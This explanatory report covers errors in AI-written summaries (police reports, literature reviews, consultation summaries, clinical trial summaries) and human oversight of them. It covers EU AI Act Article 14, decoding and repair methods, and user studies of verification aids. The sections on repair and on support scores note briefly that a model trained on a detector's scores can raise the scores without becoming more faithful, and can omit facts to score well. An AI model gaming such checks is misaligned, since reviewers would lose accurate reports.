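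- **The first draft.** The agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the CalMatters summary of the bill.
- **An audit trail.** This must identify the person who used AI to create the report. A California Senate press release adds that the agency must also identify the video or audio behind it.

Keeping the first draft helps a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. If a long draft and the final report are identical, the lawyer can ask how carefully the officer read the draft. But if the officer missed an error the software made, the error is in both versions, and only the recording can reveal it. The audit trail may therefore be more useful than the draft, if someone has time to watch the footage.

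Signing the report makes the officer responsible for the text but doesn't make errors easier to notice. The officer must state that they reviewed the report, but not that they replayed the recording. Once the officer signs, a false sentence suggested by the software becomes part of the officer's own account, and prosecutors and judges may rely on it.

Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned in the press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth". That can happen when officers write the reports themselves, but AI adds another source of error, and the signed report may not show which sentences the officer wrote.

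### Literature reviews and public consultations

A police report usually covers one incident, so a lawyer knows which recording to ask for. A literature review may draw on hundreds of papers. Its citations let a reader check individual statements, but not whether choosing different papers would have changed the conclusion.

In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had a language model review research on changing food systems. They gave it the same prompt with two different selections from 280 papers, which overlapped by only 20%. Nobody had asked for a particular slant, but the review was mainstream and politically neutral when the model had chosen the papers, and critical and more attentive to power when the researchers had chosen them.

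Both reviews could describe every cited paper accurately, so checking the citations one by one would not reveal how the choice of papers affected the reviews. Lahlou and colleagues found that the model's reviews looked well informed at first, and that the gaps appeared only on closer reading. A reader has to know the field to find them, but people learn a field by reading the papers that the model now reviews for them. Over time, relying on such reviews could leave fewer people able to notice what is missing. The researchers made one comparison on one topic and judged the results themselves, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

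Many statements in a summary of a public consultation don't come from any single comment. "Most residents support the closure", for example, depends on every comment the council received. If there were 5,000 comments, an official could read 100 at random and estimate support to within about ten percentage points.

The same sample would be a poor check for omissions. If ten of the 5,000 comments warned that ambulances would take longer, the sample would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The ten people who wrote those comments are best placed to notice the omission. They can see that the summary doesn't mention ambulances, but they can't tell whether the council rejected their point or never saw it.

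### Could a reviewer who sees only a summary satisfy the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The design must let overseers understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

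These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists both articles among those affected. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the Commission wanted the start to depend on when technical standards became available, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027.

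According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

Assessing whether a person is creditworthy is one of the Annex III uses. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan and gives the loan officer a summary of the applicant's file. The summary mentions two missed payments but leaves out a letter in which another bank admits that its own mistake caused them. The officer can override the recommendation but sees no reason to. Because the officer can't tell that the system has malfunctioned, reading the summary alone would probably not meet the purpose of Article 14.

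The bank could reasonably reply that the article requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate, and that it concerns what the system enables people to do. A link to the full file might be enough, even if the officer rarely opened it, or the bank might have a second team compare a sample of summaries with the files. There are no rulings on the question because the duty has not taken effect.

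Article 14's call for awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since warnings about AI errors have not done much to help people find them. Many of the summaries discussed in this section also fall outside the article. For example, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police, but doesn't mention drafting police reports, ordinary literature reviews or meeting minutes.

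### When can a summary improve oversight?

Ministers, judges and heads of hospital departments worked from other people's summaries long before language models existed, and human assistants also make mistakes. The British doctors who summarised patient records made about as many errors as GPT-4 did. If nobody would otherwise look at a document, an AI summary gives people some chance of noticing a problem in it.

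If checking one of the 1,000 invented documents against its source takes ten times as long as reading the AI text, reviewers could check 100 documents in the time it takes to read all 1,000 texts. Those 100 would contain about five of the serious errors, and the reviewers would catch three. Reviewers who read all 1,000 texts would catch five. At these detection rates, reading only the AI text catches more errors whenever checking the source takes more than six times as long.

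But the manager would learn more about the process from the smaller number of careful checks. The true error rate is 5%. Finding three errors in 100 carefully checked documents suggests a rate of about 3%, while finding five in 1,000 quickly read documents suggests 0.5%. Reading everything quickly can therefore correct more errors but give a less accurate picture of how well the process works.

The comparison with human assistants also has limits. An assistant who attended a meeting can answer questions from memory, but a model that has only a summary has no other record. Different assistants tend to make different mistakes. If every department uses the same model, the same kind of omission can appear in all their reports, and comparing the reports won't reveal it.

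The case for summaries is therefore strongest when reviewers can open the sources and sometimes do, when a missed error is easy to reverse, and when the summary comes from something other than the system whose work it describes. A hospital committee with 40 trial reports and time to read five could sensibly use AI summaries to choose the five. It would still have to accept that a report that mentions kidney problems might not be chosen because its summary left them out.

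## What reduces the errors, and what helps people catch them?

Developers can change how a model writes so that it makes fewer errors, and organisations can make the remaining errors easier for reviewers to find. Changes to the model help somewhat, but some can make a summary more faithful by making it less complete. The best evidence supports showing reviewers the source's own words instead of a model's explanation of why its text is right.

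### Giving the source more weight

Context-aware decoding gives the source more weight against what the model learned in training. At every step, the software runs the model twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it, and favours the tokens that the source makes more likely. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to this score for a token y:

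score(y) = (1 + α) × logit(y | source) − α × logit(y | no source)

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, which the software converts into a probability. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours the source. At α = 0, the model writes as usual.

Suppose a model summarising the falls trial can continue only with "may reduce" or "reduces". With α = 0.5, some invented starting probabilities would change like this:

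| Wording | Without the source | With the source | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| may reduce | 10% | 40% | 62% |
| reduces | 90% | 60% | 38% |

The report makes "may reduce" four times as likely as it would otherwise be, and the adjustment is enough to put it ahead.

The method can also make a correct token less likely. If the token has a probability of 98% without the source and 90% with it, the same calculation lowers it to 79%. Adaptive methods such as *CoCoA* (2025) try to limit this by varying the adjustment. Running the model twice also doubles the computation, and the method requires the model's logits, which commercial chatbots generally don't provide.

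*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes a related approach that adds directly to the scores of tokens the source supports. Neither approach does much to prevent swapped figures, because 14 and 22 both appear in the trial report. An entailment check might catch the swap. *PrefixNLI* (2025) applies one to unfinished text, so the software can steer the model away from an error as it arises.

Many tests of these methods have used news summaries and short questions. *PrefixNLI* used a model with only one billion parameters for its comparison with context-aware decoding. The strongest current models already follow their sources most of the time, so they may gain less from these methods.

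### Rewarding support and asking for quotations

Developers can also train a model to write claims that the source supports. Roit and colleagues did this by rewarding summaries that an entailment classifier scored highly. The method requires no extra computation once the model is in use, but the training reinforces whatever the classifier scores highly, including copying the source or saying very little.

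More simply, users can ask the model to copy out the relevant passages before it summarises them, so that it has the source's exact wording close at hand when it writes the summary. Chatbots sometimes alter quotations, so it is worth using software to check whether each one appears word for word in the source.

A genuine quotation doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. A model could copy "may reduce falls" correctly and then write "reduces falls" in its summary. If it never copies the source's sentence about kidney problems, the summary will probably leave them out.

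The order of claim and quotation also matters. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reading tool that prompts GPT-4o to write a key point and then copy the text that supports it. The quotation helps readers check the point, but it can't affect the point's wording because the model writes the point first.

### Repeating sentences or lengthening the instructions

A pilot study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried two other changes to the prompt. Six models wrote 336 summaries of eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology. Some prompts repeated one or two sentences from the abstract, and others gave longer instructions.

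Repeating sentences in the prompt made the summaries more similar to the abstracts. The average across six similarity measures rose from 0.55 with the plain prompt to 0.63 with two key sentences repeated and 0.68 with two random ones, so choosing important sentences brought no benefit over choosing random ones. Asking for "a concise abstract" lowered the similarity in meaning, and adding a list of sections to include made no significant difference.

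This doesn't show that repetition reduces errors, because nobody checked the summaries for them. A model that sees a sentence twice may just copy more of it. The evidence is better for instructions that name a particular fault, such as the request to preserve the source's level of certainty.

### Detecting and repairing errors

A developer can also repair a text after the model has written it. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates summaries when new information arrives. A detector compares the summary with the updated source and estimates how likely each token is to need changing. The system blanks out the tokens with the highest estimates. A diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, then replaces them using the source and the surrounding words. The rest of the summary stays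 the same.

In the main test, Llama 3 8B wrote the draft summaries from the first half of a conversation or an artificial news timeline. AlignScore, an automatic measure, compared each draft and each repair with the complete source.

| | Conversations: score | Conversations: text changed | News: score | News: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.851 | – | 0.543 | – |
| Repaired draft | 0.879 | 9% | 0.690 | 31% |
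| New summary of the whole source | 0.826 | 77% | 0.860 | 87% |

For conversations, the system repaired only the quarter of drafts that the detector scored as most suspect. When it repaired all of them, the score was only 0.858, probably because many drafts were already fine and editing made them worse.

Finding the exact words to change seems to matter less than the design would lead one to expect. When the software blanked out random tokens in the same drafts, the score still rose to 0.873, which was about four-fifths of the full gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing which summaries to repair and using the source to rewrite parts of them.

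Repair improved summaries less when Llama had written them from the whole source, which is more usual. Their score rose from 0.826 to 0.836 for conversations and from 0.860 to 0.864 for news.

Repairing summaries also introduced errors. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, found an average of 0.33 new unsupported claims in each repaired conversation summary, compared with 0.49 in each one written from scratch. One of the researchers checked ten news examples by hand. The drafts averaged 4.0 unsupported claims and the repaired versions 2.4, while the summaries written from scratch had none. Repair suits a summary with a few isolated errors, but starting again is safer when much of the summary is wrong.

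Zou and colleagues also tried generating many possible repairs and keeping the one with the highest AlignScore. On the news summaries, this raised the AlignScore of a faster version of the system from 0.638 to 0.784. But its score on BLEURT, which compares a summary with a reference summary, stayed at 0.35. The summaries may be somewhat more faithful, but picking them by AlignScore would raise their AlignScore even if they weren't. Training a model on a detector's scores could likewise raise those scores without making the model's text more faithful.

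### Fewer errors by saying less

A support score doesn't penalise a summary for leaving out half of its source. In the conversation test, drafts based on half the conversation scored higher on support than new summaries of the whole (0.851 against 0.826). But when the model judge rated how well each summary included the later information, from 0 to 2, the drafts averaged 0.01 and the new summaries 1.96.

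A small edit can have the same effect. The table shows how three edits change the support and coverage of the earlier example for counting claims: "The drug reduces falls in adults over 65: 14 of 100 fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo."

| Edit | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 (67%) | 3/4 (75%) |
| Delete the claim that the drug reduces falls | 2/2 (100%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| Change "reduces" to "may reduce" | 3/3 (100%) | 3/4 (75%) |
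| Change it and add the kidney problems | 4/4 (100%) | 4/4 (100%) |

If training rewards a model only for making claims that its sources support, a summary that leaves out a fact can score as well as a complete one. Developers can also reward coverage, but they then have to decide which facts matter.

Longer summaries are not necessarily less faithful. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) at the health software company Careology used a model to score 103 summaries by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Longer summaries tended to be more complete (correlation about 0.4) and only slightly less faithful (about −0.1). More complete summaries also tended to be slightly more faithful (0.26), although the paper describes a potential trade-off between the two. However, the completeness scores are not very reliable, because summaries mostly scored low for not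 repeating the patient's name.

A claim that some remedy reduces hallucinations therefore means little without the omission rate.

### The whole document, passages or an explanation?

None of these remedies removes every error, so someone still has to check the text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check. They showed 162 people in the United States answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. For each article, participants judged whether five answers were correct: the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

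About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers created the wrong answers by asking a model for plausible errors, such as placing a study in Alberta instead of Scotland.

One group of 54 people had the whole article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The remaining 54 had a model's explanation of the answer. The last two groups could not open the full article.

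| | Whole document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but they hide a large difference in the kinds of mistake people made. Let m be the share of wrong answers that a group accepted. Accepting a right answer raises both the acceptance rate and the accuracy, so the gap between the two rates depends only on the wrong answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

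acceptance − accuracy = 0.3m − 0.3(1 − m)

For the people with explanations, the gap is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so m is about 0.60, meaning they accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers. People with the whole document accepted 26%, and people with passages accepted 19%. Yet all three groups were about equally confident.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rare. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with explanations would be right about 95% of the time, more often than either of the other groups. They would still accept 60% of the errors.

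The instructions partly explain this result. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong despite its instructions. A neutral prompt might have misled people less. Irons and colleagues also suggest giving the case for and against each answer, which may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

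An explanation also gives reviewers a verdict that they would have to reach themselves from a passage. In earlier research on automation, tools that gathered information often helped people, but tools that recommended decisions made them less likely to notice errors.

For simple answers, such as the study's location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A single sentence can settle such a question, so passages can save time with little loss of accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole document judged more accurately than people with explanations. They also did better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

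The whole document is probably better for harder checks. Three paragraphs can't show that a list of threats is complete, because a fourth may contain another. By the same calculation as before, people with passages also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the whole document. Perhaps the passages didn't contain enough to confirm those answers.

Source passages probably help people least with catching omissions, because the search that finds the passages starts from what the AI wrote. In a fifty-page report on the falls drug, a search based on "the drug reduces falls" would find the main result but could easily miss the page about kidney problems.

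The participants were members of the public reading articles for general readers, so professionals reading long records may behave differently. The researchers also excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the material, so the results show how each kind of help affects people who look at it.

### Do people follow links to the source?

Many products attach links to their statements instead of showing the source text. A link helps only if the page supports the statement and the reader opens it.

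According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a 2023 audit of AI search engines found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences the engines generated. Google's 2026 overviews did better in a later study, but the two studies counted differently.

People also open few links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, with no instructions about the references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The study was small, and it could not detect when someone read a visible reference without hovering over it or clicking it.

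Most of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said they verified answers at least some of the time. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, showing sources or the AI's confidence slightly changed what people thought of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

A confidence rating may discourage checking. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. The paper cites earlier work in which people who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still relied on some wrong answers.

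Putting the evidence beside the text saves people from opening a link. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a detailed version of this with 26 researchers at NASA. The interface split the AI's answers and the scientific papers into separate claims. It then marked claims in an answer that the papers did not support and claims in the papers that the answer left out.

Participants edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, against 4.22 with citations), but they left about as much of the draft unchanged (a similarity of 0.75, against 0.73). They also rated PaperTrail as less usable.

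Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious without changing their behaviour. But they measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they corrected. Changing "reduces" to "may reduce" would fix the worst error in a summary but barely affect that measure. The study therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a layout that arranges source documents on a canvas, with lines from the claims in a summary to the evidence for them. People judged summaries more accurately and with less effort than when the same evidence appeared in a linear layout. The gains were clearest in tasks about which documents were relevant. One version grouped documents by topic and placed each summary sentence near its evidence. This gives reviewers a way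 to notice omissions, because a group with no sentence nearby may be a topic the summary left out.

There is less evidence for other tools. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked answers using short supporting passages and judged that the passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Without adequate passages, they often went back to keyword search. Five researchers tried TreeReader, which shows the source text when a reader points at a summary, and mostly gave it good ratings, but the ratings don't show whether the researchers caught more errors.

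*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a tool that rates how closely the wording of an answer matches the source. An answer with swapped figures could still get a high rating and look reliable. Ahmad and colleagues at Careology added the source data next to each summary, but clinicians had not yet tested the change.

### Marked changes, stored drafts and random audits

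None of these experiments tested marked changes, stored drafts or random audits with reviewers, so the case for them here rests on reasoning and arithmetic.

Marking changes helps less when the marks cover most of the page, as with the student essays. In Zou and colleagues' conversation test, about 9% of the text would be highlighted after a repair, compared with 77% for a new summary. Users can get a similar benefit by asking a model for a list of proposed edits instead of a rewritten document, then accepting or rejecting each one.

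An organisation that keeps the source, the model's first draft and the approved version can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, an auditor who compared the drafts with their sources could find that the better reviewers had caught 60% of the serious errors. Nobody could tell from the approved versions alone whether the model had made 20 serious errors or 200. California's rule on keeping the first drafts of police reports would allow this comparison where the recording also survives.

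Comparing every document with its source would be slow, so an auditor can check a sample. The sample has to be random because auditors who pick documents that look suspicious will miss errors in fluent ones. If 5% of documents contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes none of them is about 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 documents and 5% for 60.

As a rule of thumb, if an audit finds no errors in n documents, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A clean audit of 100 documents is therefore evidence that the rate is below about 3%, not that it is zero.

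This assumes that auditors notice every error in the documents they check. To estimate the share they catch, an organisation could plant known errors in test copies, as the researchers did in the simulated inbox, and keep those copies out of real use.

### Checking a summary of the falls trial

Suppose a reviewer for the hospital committee receives the original three-sentence trial report and this summary:

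> This breakthrough drug reduces falls in older patients. Only 14 of 200 people who took it fell, against 22 on placebo.

The reviewer should read the report first, so that the summary doesn't influence what they look for or remember. Before opening the summary, they write down what the committee needs to know: who took part, what happened in each group, how certain the result is and what harm the report mentions. They then compare the two texts.

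| Check | Report | Summary | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Two people on the drug developed kidney problems, and the trial counted falls within six months | Mentions neither | Add both |
| Figures | 14 of 100 on the drug, 22 of 100 on placebo | 14 of 200 on the drug, no total for placebo | Restore both totals |
| Scope | Adults over 65 | Older patients | Restore the age limit |
| Certainty | May reduce | Reduces | Restore "may" |
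| Tone | No praise | "Breakthrough" and "only" | Delete both words |

The reviewer has to check each number together with its group, total and period. Looking up the numbers one at a time would not reveal the error, because 14, 22 and 200 all appear in the report.

Deleting words of praise may not be enough to correct the tone. The reviewer should also check that the summary gives the benefit and the harm in comparable terms, such as plain counts for both.

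The corrected summary reads:

> The drug may reduce falls in adults over 65. Within six months, 14 of the 100 people who took it fell, against 22 of 100 on placebo. Two people taking it developed kidney problems.

The reviewer compares this version with the report again, since a correction can introduce a new error. A similar checklist made model judges much better at rejecting altered texts, but that doesn't show how much a checklist would help people.

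For a fifty-page report, the reviewer can check the figures against retrieved passages, but should read the conclusions and limitations in full to check that the summary matches their scope and certainty. To find omissions, the reviewer also needs to search the report for topics missing from the summary. For example, a search for "adverse events" could lead to two kidney cases on page 28, even if the summary has nothing about side effects.
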